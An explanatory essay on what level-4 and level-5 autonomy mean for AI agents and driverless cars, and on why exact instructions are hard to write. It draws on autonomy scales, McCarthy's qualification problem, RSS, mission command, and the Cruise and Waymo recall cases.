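# Directing and overseeing level-4 and level-5 autonomous systems

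## What level 4 and level 5 autonomy mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do and does it with little or no human involvement. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are software built around one or more AI models, usually large language models, that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Engineers and researchers grade such systems on numbered scales. Levels 4 and 5 are the top two on both the standard scale for cars and a 2025 scale for AI agents that later writers have adopted. People who deploy a system at these levels want it to do what they asked, and they want somebody to remain answerable for what it does. Both are harder to achieve when nobody is controlling the system, so it matters exactly what the levels leave to a person.

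### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows one request through each level of its scale. A user wants an agent's help in working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The division of work between user and agent changes from level to level, but the agent keeps the same model, tools (it can operate a screen, browse the web, run code and write documents) and computer, which it shares with the user.

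At level 1 the user is an **operator**. She breaks the request into smaller jobs, decides to read reports before looking at data, and opens the search engine herself. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and completes lines of code as she types. It may propose an action, but it doesn't carry it out until she agrees.

At level 2 she is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. The agent does the reading while she works in parallel on the hypotheses and data analysis. When it hits a paywall, it notifies her, and she decides that it can skip the article. She can take over at any moment if she sees it repeating a search in a loop or inventing references.

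At level 3, the user becomes a **consultant**. The agent plans and executes over long stretches and asks her for direction, such as which literature to explore further or whether the references look reliable. She can comment, pause the work and request changes, but she may not be able to take control or edit the agent's output directly.

At level 4 she is an **approver**. The agent shows her its plan but does not wait for comments. It chooses the sources, narrows the research questions and picks the datasets. It asks her for any passwords the databases require and any access keys the analysis tools require. It ignores articles it cannot reach, and reworks the analysis if she has no key. Before writing the report, it chooses a format, a casual document in bullet points, and waits for her to approve or reject it. A level-3 agent might instead have asked her what she wanted from the report.

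At level 5 she is an **observer**. She makes the request and receives a finished report, with code and figures. In between, the agent revises its own plan, finds its own data, and overcomes or works around every obstacle.

At level 4, the user only resolves blockers and approves consequential actions, though she can specify before the work starts which actions need her approval. A blocker is a point where the agent has failed and cannot continue, or lacks a credential. The agent has to recognise other consequential actions for itself, which Feng and colleagues count among the open questions. In their own example, the agent picks the dataset for an economic report without asking, then asks about bullet points, although the choice of data will probably shape the report's conclusions more than its layout will.

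At level 5, the user can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch that shuts down everything the agent is doing. She cannot give input or redirect the work. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a case for building them when the material is so complex that a user would introduce errors, or when the agent runs in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

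The step from level 4 to level 5 can be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level-5 agent succeeds and a level-4 agent fails, so the level-4 agent is rated safer. But if it failed only because it needed someone to click once to approve, the two agents carry similar risks.

An approver does not have to be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. A level-4 agent could therefore send all its approval requests to another program and still fit the definition. Anyone who relies on level 4 for human control has to check whether a person is answering those requests.

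### The driving scale, and why its level 4 is different

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its scale of driving automation, J3016, in 2014. The 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). The level depends on the roles that the design assigns to the person, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of how each actually behaves. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting that role. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can operate at level 2 on one road and level 4 on another.

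A level-4 system does all the driving within its **operational design domain**, the set of conditions for which the developer designed it. These conditions include types of road, speeds, light and weather, and often a boundary on a map. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a feature that works only in a geo-fenced city centre. A level-5 system has no such limit. Waymo's driverless taxis, which work in designated cities, are level 4. As of late 2025, nobody had built a level-5 car.

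**Fallback** is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its domain. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, and if that person does not respond, the car may stop in its lane. At levels 4 and 5, the system must bring the car to a **minimal risk condition** without human help. Following SAE, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. An example is a car stopped on a wide shoulder with its emergency flashers on.

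It is less clear whether a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic has reached a minimal risk condition. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes three cases. In the first, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic; in the second, a blizzard blocks a narrow road. No driving system could reach the shoulder in either case, so stopping in the lane is the best available outcome. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys the sensors. The car could still roll to the shoulder, but the system can't detect whether the way is clear, so it stops where it is. Under J3016, the minimal risk condition can vary with the system's own failure, so this stop also counts.

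The post objects that the definition then becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can manage, every system that can stop at all satisfies it, and level 3 can no longer be distinguished from level 4. The post proposes separating the *attainable* condition, the best this system can do in its present state, from the *expected* one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle and makes no allowance for the system's defects. It admits that the line between the driving system and the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either. Still, the objection seems right, and it also applies to AI agents. A developer's promise that an agent will "fail safely" is empty if the developer counts whatever the agent does when stuck as safe.

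Even a proper stop may not be enough, because other road users still have to get around the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses incidents from municipal reports and public records to argue that slowing or stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but doesn't guarantee that the car fits safely into roads that people govern.

A level-4 agent asks for approval and may be unable to continue until it has an answer, whereas a level-4 driverless taxi asks no passenger for approval. ISO/SAE International specifies that passengers on board are "neither drivers nor fallback-ready users". The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision allows some alerts to people in a level-4 vehicle, but the system remains responsible for reaching a safe stop whether or not anyone reacts.

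| Level | Driving: who handles a failure | AI agent: what the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A person, ready to take over on request | Gives feedback and direction when consulted |
| 4 | The system, within a limited domain | Resolves blockers, signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | The system, on any road | Reads logs, can switch everything off |

The driving scale limits where the system may operate alone, while the agent scale limits how little the user takes part in the work. A driverless taxi would be nearer to level 5 on the agent scale, at least if the passenger counts as the user. The operating company may be more involved than the passenger, for example through remote support. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) mentions new terms for such support among that year's main changes.

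In another respect, a level-5 agent takes over more than a level-5 car does. SAE's levels grade only the driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, braking and watching the road. Scheduling the trip and choosing its destination and waypoints fall outside that task. In the standard's example of a level-5 trip, an owner sends the car to a particular airport to collect several relatives. The level-5 agent in the research example also receives a destination, as a request, but it chooses every waypoint itself, including the questions the report will answer.

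### Older scales and other level 4s

Both scales have a precursor from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, drew up ten levels of automation. At the first level, a person does the whole job. At the tenth, a computer decides and acts on its own, and also decides whether to tell anyone. The middle levels distinguish a computer that acts only if a person approves from one that acts unless a person stops it. The OECD's recent classification of AI systems uses the same distinction to separate a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop".

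Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, named after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and, for full autonomy, agent. They use "consultant" for the AI at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the human at level 3. Lassiter and Bent (2026) tabulate these scales in *Defining AI Agents* and add that most of what people now call AI agents would not reach Morris and colleagues' "agent" level.

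Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in 2025. Their level-4 agent performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in others. This is a third meaning of level 4, closer to the driverless taxi than to the agent whose user acts as an approver. A buyer therefore learns little from an advertisement for a level-4 agent unless the vendor names the scale.

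### Autonomy, agency, capability and automation

Feng and colleagues define **autonomy** as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They define **agency** as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, where "intention" loosely means whatever prompts the action. In practice, a system's agency is the range of things it can do with its tools and access.

An agent's autonomy and agency can vary independently. Suppose one agent can only use a calculator, but runs unsupervised all day in the background of an application, processing large volumes of sums. It has high autonomy and low agency. A second agent can browse, run code and change files, but asks its user before each step. It has a good deal of agency and very little autonomy. A developer can therefore adjust either one alone, for example by removing a tool to reduce agency or by making the agent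 ask its user before a step to reduce autonomy.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate agency on a separate five-level scale. At the lowest level, a model reasons over text it is given. The next three levels cover harmless local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts. The highest level covers changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final filings. They point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A payment, for example, is no easier to recover if a human approved it.

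**Capability** is how well a system performs, which developers usually measure with benchmark tasks. An excellent model without tools has high capability but little agency. It is more alarming when a poor model has access to a company's bank account, because that system has a lot of agency and little capability.

**Automation** means only that a machine performs the task. SAE prefers this word and lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, since a vehicle that depends on communication with outside parties is better described as cooperative. Control engineers draw the line elsewhere. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, without external intervention. He expresses the level of autonomy as a product:

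L = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

An airport train on fixed rails faces few uncertainties, mostly in the flow of passengers at each station. A car in a city faces traffic lights, unexpected pedestrians, drivers who change lanes without warning, and weather that affects its sensors and brakes. For the same set of goals, the system that copes with more uncertainty has the higher level of autonomy, L. Antsaklis observes that without uncertainty, an engineer could program the whole course of action in advance.

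The calculator is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, because nobody supervises it, but has little autonomy by Antsaklis's, because sums contain few surprises. The choice of definition also affects whether fully autonomous systems already exist. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, which is plausible if full autonomy includes broad competence in an unpredictable world. If it requires only a design that leaves the user nothing to do, narrow programs met the standard long ago. Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful for questions of oversight, because it describes something a developer decides and can change. Antsaklis's definition explains why anybody would want such a system.

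### How an evaluator could measure a level

If autonomy is a matter of design, a benchmark score cannot measure it. Feng and colleagues propose an **assisted evaluation**, in which the agent works through a set of tasks with a person or another AI agent on standby as the user. The evaluators set a success threshold, T, and then proceed in rounds.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all the main ones, it counts as level 5.
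2. If it falls short, the user begins to give level-4 help, such as approvals and rejections, and keeps a record of it. If that is not enough, the next round adds level-3 help, and so on down.
3. The evaluators assign the level that matches the help the user was giving when the agent first reached T.

Suppose the threshold T is 80 per cent on each of several groups of office tasks. An agent that manages 60 per cent alone, and 85 per cent when a user approves or rejects its proposals, is a level-4 agent. Placing an agent at level 1 takes all five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there. An outside body could draw on the result to issue a certificate that caps the level at which the agent may operate.

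The procedure is a sketch, and it does not quite measure what the definition describes. If a developer has built in user approval for every login screen but the test tasks contain no login screens, the agent will pass the first round alone and be rated level 5, although level 5 by definition gives the user no means of involvement. The test can also err in the other direction, because it records an incompetent agent's need for help as low autonomy. The measured level therefore depends on capability, which the definition set aside, and the same agent can drop a level if the threshold T is higher or the tasks are harder. This is perhaps what Antsaklis's account would predict, since it holds that a system is autonomous only with respect to particular goals and particular uncertainties. Any report of a measured level should include the tasks and the threshold.

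### Two demands on the same system

A system's **principal** is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. When an agent takes its requests from another agent, the user is a program, but there is normally still a human principal behind it. Principals want a level-4 or level-5 system to make useful decisions, which includes handling what they did not foresee without repeatedly asking them for instructions. They also want those decisions to stay governable, so that they can find out what the system is doing, correct or stop it, and answer for the result. **Oversight** usually means approving, monitoring, correcting and stopping what the system does. A system's **discretion** is the set of decisions that the principal leaves to it.

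Some systems meet both demands easily. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It works almost alone, but it can only read outside sources and cannot alter any official record, so a mistake does little harm and a supervisor can catch it later. They contrast it with an agent that runs a whole procurement process and writes to authoritative records at every step. This second agent would be far more valuable, but they judge it the hardest to put into practice. They argue that when a system does more without people, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so it should be able to do less. Yet a very tightly constrained system brings almost no practical benefit. Their reasoning is qualitative, with a sketched diagram and no measurements, but the direction of the trade-off is hard to dispute.

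The conflict arises from the uncertainty Antsaklis describes. A principal who could foresee every circumstance could specify the right action for each and would not need the system's judgement. That judgement is useful in circumstances nobody foresaw, where nobody has checked in advance what the system will do. The principal can ask to approve such decisions as they arise, but this causes delay, and she may become less attentive over time. Where the material is too complex for her to follow, as Feng and colleagues suggest it sometimes will be, her involvement may make the result worse. She would then have to choose between the better decision and the one she can check.

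## What an exact instruction would have to contain

A principal who foresaw every circumstance could write an **exact instruction**, one that settles which action is right in every circumstance the system may meet. Mathematically, such an instruction is a function. If C is the set of circumstances the system may meet and A is the set of actions it can take, the instruction gives one action in A for each circumstance in C:

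f : C → A

A thermostat runs on a function of this kind, turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off at 19 or above. A **constraint** is looser, because it gives a set of permitted actions for each circumstance and lets the system choose among them. Each constraint a principal adds can shrink those sets. If every set is reduced to a single action, and it is the right one, the constraints amount to an exact instruction.

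### Four forms of direction

People don't usually give directions as functions. Suppose a manager about to go on holiday wants an AI agent with access to her email to clear her inbox. She could give that direction in any of four forms.

| Form | What she might write | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of steps | Open the oldest message, archive it, repeat until none are left | Nothing, until a step fails |
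| Goal | Get the inbox to zero by five o'clock | Any method, including deletion |
| Goal with constraints | Get the inbox to zero by five, but delete nothing and send nothing | Any method within those limits |
| Stated purpose | I'm away for two weeks and nothing urgent should wait for me | The method, and whether an empty inbox is worth aiming for |

The steps stop working at the first surprise, such as a full archive folder. An agent that knows the goal can look for another way to empty the inbox, but one way is to delete everything. Her constraints rule out only the bad methods she thought of, so the agent could still move every message into a folder she will never open. If the agent knows her purpose, it has a reason to leave the landlord's note about tomorrow's boiler inspection where she will see it, even though the inbox then isn't empty. But it also has to decide what counts as urgent,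 and two competent human assistants might disagree about that.

### Precise, complete and correct

An exact instruction needs three separate qualities. An instruction is **precise** if competent readers who know the facts would pick the same action wherever it applies. It is **complete** if it applies in every circumstance, and **correct** if the actions it specifies are the ones the principal would want.

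An instruction can have any one of these qualities without the other two:

- "Delete every outside message older than thirty days" is precise. It gives no direction about newer mail, and it is wrong if an old message holds the only copy of a signed lease.
- "Delete whatever looks unimportant and archive the rest" is complete, since every message falls under one half or the other. But "unimportant" is vague, and messages that need an answer will vanish into the archive.
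- "Don't lose anything I might need" is correct as far as it goes. It is vague about what she might need and gives no direction about the rest.

"Delete everything" is precise, because a programmer could implement it in one line, and complete, because it covers every message. When people say that computers need exact instructions, they often mean only precise ones. Correctness is harder because it depends on what the principal wants. A perfectly clear objective can still be badly chosen, so nobody can check correctness by reading the instruction alone.

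### How many cases an inbox contains

How to handle a single email correctly depends on many yes-or-no facts. Is the sender a person? Does the manager know them? Does the message ask for a reply, and has she already sent one? Does it contain a deadline, and has the deadline passed? Does it have an attachment, and does she have another copy? Does she have to keep the email for tax or legal reasons? Is a colleague waiting on the same thread?

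Those ten questions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of answers. Ten more, such as whether she is in a dispute with the sender or whether the message is a forgery, bring the total to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If she spent one minute deciding on each combination, the first ten questions would take her about 17 hours, and all twenty would take nearly nine years of full-time work.

The manager has less to write than these figures imply. Some combinations cannot occur, since a deadline can't have passed if the message never contained one. A short rule can also settle many cases at once. "Archive anything that isn't from a person" is seven words long and covers 512 combinations, half the first table. But the manager hasn't looked at those combinations, and one of them may describe an automated notice from her bank asking her to confirm a payment today. To know that the rule is correct, she must either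 check the combinations it covers or have some general reason to believe that no exception matters.

The table also contains only the questions she thought of. If she missed a twenty-first relevant fact, there would be no blank row to show the omission. Each existing row would cover two different cases, and the action she had chosen might be right in only one of them.

### The conditions nobody lists

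Researchers in artificial intelligence met this difficulty early. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, used a list of each action's preconditions, the facts that had to be true before the program could use the action. An engineer could write this list for a small world of blocks and rooms, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, argued that nobody could finish one for the ordinary world. He called this the **qualification problem**.

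McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A writer can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still be able to think of another. McCarthy also imagined giving someone the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, and the solver objecting that a sea monster might swallow the boat. He thought it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve it without being told.

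His remedy was a form of logic called **circumscription**. It lets a program conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, so the writer doesn't have to rule out every possible obstacle. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. If the program learns that the boat has a hole, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat is usable. But the program is acting on a guess, so someone or something has to notice when the guess has failed and work out what to do instead.

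Economists and lawyers face a similar problem with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party must do in every possible situation, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) presents it as the ideal way to align an AI system with what people want. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, negotiating terms for an unlikely situation may cost more than the terms are worth, and some facts cannot be proved to a court afterwards.

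Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI. They compare a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. Both leave out some of what the people who wrote them care about. Human contracts, they write, are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", but people manage to work under them, helped by outside law and custom that fill some of the gaps. A removal firm's contract may not mention leaving the front door open overnight, but the firm's workers know they mustn't, and a court would probably agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can use law and custom to interpret an incomplete instruction, as people do.

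The comparison is imperfect because much of contract theory concerns parties who exploit gaps for their own profit, and a software agent may have no profit to pursue. It is still useful because the part of the theory that rests on limited foresight applies to AI even without a profit motive. The paper offers a research agenda rather than a tested remedy.

### Two rules that failed on the road

Driverless taxis provide unusually good evidence about written rules because American manufacturers must file explanations of safety defects with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Two of these filings describe level-4 cars that followed a rule from their developers and did something the developers did not want.

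On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car in the next lane operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), describes a subsystem that detects a collision and selects the response. Often the car pulls over out of traffic, and otherwise it stays where it is. The choice depends on who else is involved, where the impact falls and how severe it seems, so the subsystem is a small function from circumstances to actions. On 2 October the software classified the impact as a side impact and commanded a pull-over, when Cruise wanted the car to stay still.

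*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the investigation reports Cruise commissioned. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. The manoeuvre was under way by the time remote staff connected to the car. A left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped early only because its wheel slipped against her body, which triggered a fault response; otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The investigators found no failed hardware or software. Koopman notes that Cruise staff had called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

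The crash shows that an exact instruction must also include a reliable way of telling circumstances apart. A system can apply a rule only to its own classification of the circumstances. If o(c) is what the system detects in circumstance c, the action it takes is f(o(c)). Two situations that look the same to the system will therefore produce the same action, even if one calls for pulling over and the other for staying still. Koopman's suggestion requires less of the software. After a likely collision with a pedestrian it has lost track of, the car should not move again without at least an override from remote staff.

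California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Employees at the briefings tried to show a video of the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The firm did not find that they had intended to mislead anyone. Cruise later accepted a criminal charge over a written report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Mathews, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi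 business*, 2024).

Waymo's cars have two sensible rules that apply to school buses. One keeps the car stationary for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The other makes the car avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo's filing of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rules conflicted after a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. It recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated so that staying stationary took priority over getting out of the way.

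Neither rule was vague, and each was reasonable on its own, but the instruction lacked a correct order of priority for cases where both applied. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that might conflict, and checking them once is not enough. Both of Waymo's rules had been in place before August, but the conflict appeared only when engineers changed a third component.

The update may not have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined why. In a statement quoted in Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026), Waymo said its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation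 into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company also praised the school district in Austin, Texas, for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year, and puts the number by Waymo's cars there at two dozen or more. These totals don't show which group is safer, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of school buses each group met.

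Waymo has had to add other conditions too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driving at speed through freeway construction zones. Floods and roadworks are familiar hazards, and McCarthy's reader, who can always think of one more requirement, would have thought of both quickly. But an engineer has to identify every such condition before a car encounters it.

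### The argument that exactness excludes autonomy

From considerations like these, one can argue that nobody could ever give an autonomous system exact instructions:

1. An exact instruction fixes the right action in every circumstance the system may meet.
2. To write one, a person must foresee each circumstance and know the right action in it.
3. A person who can do that has left the system no decision to make.
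4. An autonomous system makes decisions of its own.
5. Therefore no system can be both exactly instructed and autonomous.

Premise 1 is a definition. Premise 2 is too strong. A programmer who writes a routine for putting names in alphabetical order has not foreseen every list of names, yet she can prove that the routine is right for all of them. She needs a good reason to trust the rule in cases she hasn't examined. Such reasons exist in closed domains like sorting, where the programmer decides what counts as an input. They are much harder to find for systems that drive on public roads or handle email, where the designer can't restrict the inputs in this way.

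An instruction can also satisfy premise 1 trivially. "Play the best move" determines the right action in every chess position, although nobody can say what that move is in most of them. "Do whatever I would want if I knew all the facts" does the same for an inbox. Instructions like these leave the system to work out the right action. For premise 3 to hold, an exact instruction must be one that the system can follow without judgement, by recognising the case and carrying out the action. Even then, recognising the case may be difficult, as it was for the Cruise car.

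Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means that the system works without a person's involvement, the premise is false, because the unsupervised calculator agent has exact instructions and works alone. That agent has no discretion, since the principal has left it no decisions. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one given. Exact instructions exclude discretion, and a system without discretion can be autonomous only where somebody has grounds to trust a fixed rule in every case the system will meet.

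Put that way, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, and the dispute is over how often those grounds exist. Two robotaxi failures cannot prove that such grounds never exist for driving. But the companies involved had large engineering teams, and each still learned about a missing case or a wrong priority from an event on the road. A principal with one afternoon to instruct an office agent is unlikely to do better.

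### Exact limits with free choice inside them

One reply is that the principal doesn't need to specify every action, because she can set exact boundaries and let the system decide what to do within them. The best-developed example is **responsibility-sensitive safety** (RSS), a set of formal rules for driverless cars. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

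RSS turns "don't hit the car in front" into a minimum distance. It assumes the worst that is reasonably likely. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind goes on accelerating for the whole of its response time before it begins to brake. The rear car must keep at least this far back:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time, then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

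Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

As long as the gap is larger than this, RSS leaves the driving software free to choose its speed, lane and route, subject to similar rules about cutting in, right of way and poor visibility. If the gap becomes too small, the car must brake at a rate of at least b_min once the response time is over. The RSS paper proves that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules and the assumptions hold. If only one car follows the rules, it will not be to blame for a collision, though another driver may still hit it.

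This is a real answer to the argument, because a principal can state a limit exactly, prove something about it, and still leave the system most of its discretion. But the limit itself contains human judgements. If the engineer in the example assumes that her own car will brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 56.5 to about 36 metres. A more cautious assumption would leave larger gaps, which other drivers would fill. The rule also needs correct measurements, and a formula for safe distance does not help if the software has lost track of a pedestrian under the car.

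The qualification problem also applies to boundaries, on a smaller scale. "Stay still after any collision" would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it is a bad rule for a car on a railway crossing. A principal can add exceptions, each of which needs its own conditions, or she can keep the rule crude and accept its drawbacks. Austin's school district wanted a crude rule when it asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were running. The rule would have been precise and easy to verify, but Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News.

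### Results that are easy to check

Some results are hard to find but easy to verify. If a principal asks a system for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, the system has to search for them. When it returns 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. The principal has written an exact test for the result without knowing the answer, and she doesn't care how the system found it. School timetables that must avoid clashes and mathematical proofs that a computer program can verify line by line are similar.

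The reply works for tasks like these. The principal specifies the result exactly and leaves the search to the system. This works as long as the test captures everything she cares about and the search does no harm along the way. For example, a timetable can pass every test for clashes and still give one teacher five late afternoons in a row, because nobody included that in the test.

The inbox fails the first condition. To check that the agent archived nothing important, the manager would have to read what it archived, which is the job she wanted to avoid. Sampling fifty messages would catch a common error but probably miss a rare one. Driving fails the second condition. A passenger can easily verify that she has arrived at the right address, but she can't tell from that how the car drove around school buses on the way. When an action is hard to reverse, the user needs to know it is right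 before the system takes it.

### Asking when the instruction runs out

The third reply is that a system can ask. The manager would have to answer at most twenty yes-or-no questions to identify an email's row among the 1,048,576, and she would never have to consider rows that don't arise. A sensible agent would need far fewer questions, since most newsletters need none.

The system still has to decide when to ask a person, and an instruction that settled this in every case would have to be exact. The Cruise car pulled over without consulting anyone because its software had misclassified the collision. A system that asks only when its confidence is low will not ask about mistakes it makes with high confidence. If it asks more often, it could interrupt the user for every message in a 300-message inbox.

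Even a well-chosen question can get a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car stopped before any other vehicle did. It then prompted remote staff to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

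The system had identified the fact that determined the right action and asked a person a yes-or-no question about it. The investigators have not yet explained the agent's answer, but the exchange replaced a correct action with an incorrect one. A safer design might let the car proceed on a remote answer only if its own sensors agree, but then the person would no longer have the final say when the sensor data is ambiguous.

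Many questions can also arrive at once. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic signals were dark. When an entire fleet meets the same surprise in the same hour, the number of people available to answer limits how useful asking can be. Clarification works best when the task can wait and the person knows something the system does not. The manager's inbox fits that description better than a moving car does, but only until she boards her flight and becomes harder to reach.

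### Fixing the purpose and leaving the method open

Armies have long had to direct people who will face situations that their commanders did not foresee. **Mission command** is the military name for telling subordinates what to achieve and why, while leaving them to decide how. It comes from *Auftragstaktik*, a practice of the Prussian and later the German army. The US Army's 2019 manual *Mission Command: Command and Control of Army Forces* describes the modern version.

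The central element of an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. An order also assigns tasks and sets limits, such as the edge of a unit's area or a line it may not cross without permission. The manual advises commanders to set only the limits they need. Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within the intent, including when their assigned task no longer serves it.

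Suppose a lieutenant has orders to seize a bridge so that the brigade can cross the river by dawn. The enemy destroys it before she arrives. If the order contained only the task, she would have nothing further to do. Because she knows the purpose, she can look for a ford, secure it and report the change. If the best ford lies outside her unit's boundary, she still has to ask permission, since knowing the purpose does not extend her authority.

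RSS and mission command differ in what they fix and what they leave open. RSS fixes a limit that a computer can calculate in advance, but it does not specify the purpose of the journey, so a car that stays parked satisfies it. Mission command fixes the purpose as well as the limits, so it can guide a subordinate in a situation nobody anticipated. However, the commander gives up certainty about what the subordinate will do. Giving up that certainty is worthwhile only if the subordinate's decisions on the spot are better than those the commander could have written down beforehand.

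According to the manual, this depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. Officers acquire these through years of common training, and a commander can judge a lieutenant by how she has handled earlier orders. This shared background resembles the external structure that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe around human contracts. A one-paragraph statement of intent is enough because the reader already knows much of what it leaves out.

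The manager could write her request as a mission order. The purpose would be that nothing urgent waits while she is away, and the limits would be that the agent must not delete anything or send anything in her name. The agent would decide how to do the sorting. If a supplier writes to complain about a late payment, the agent will have to judge whether she would call that urgent, and she may have very little evidence of how well it makes such judgements.

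## Meeting the letter of an instruction and missing its purpose

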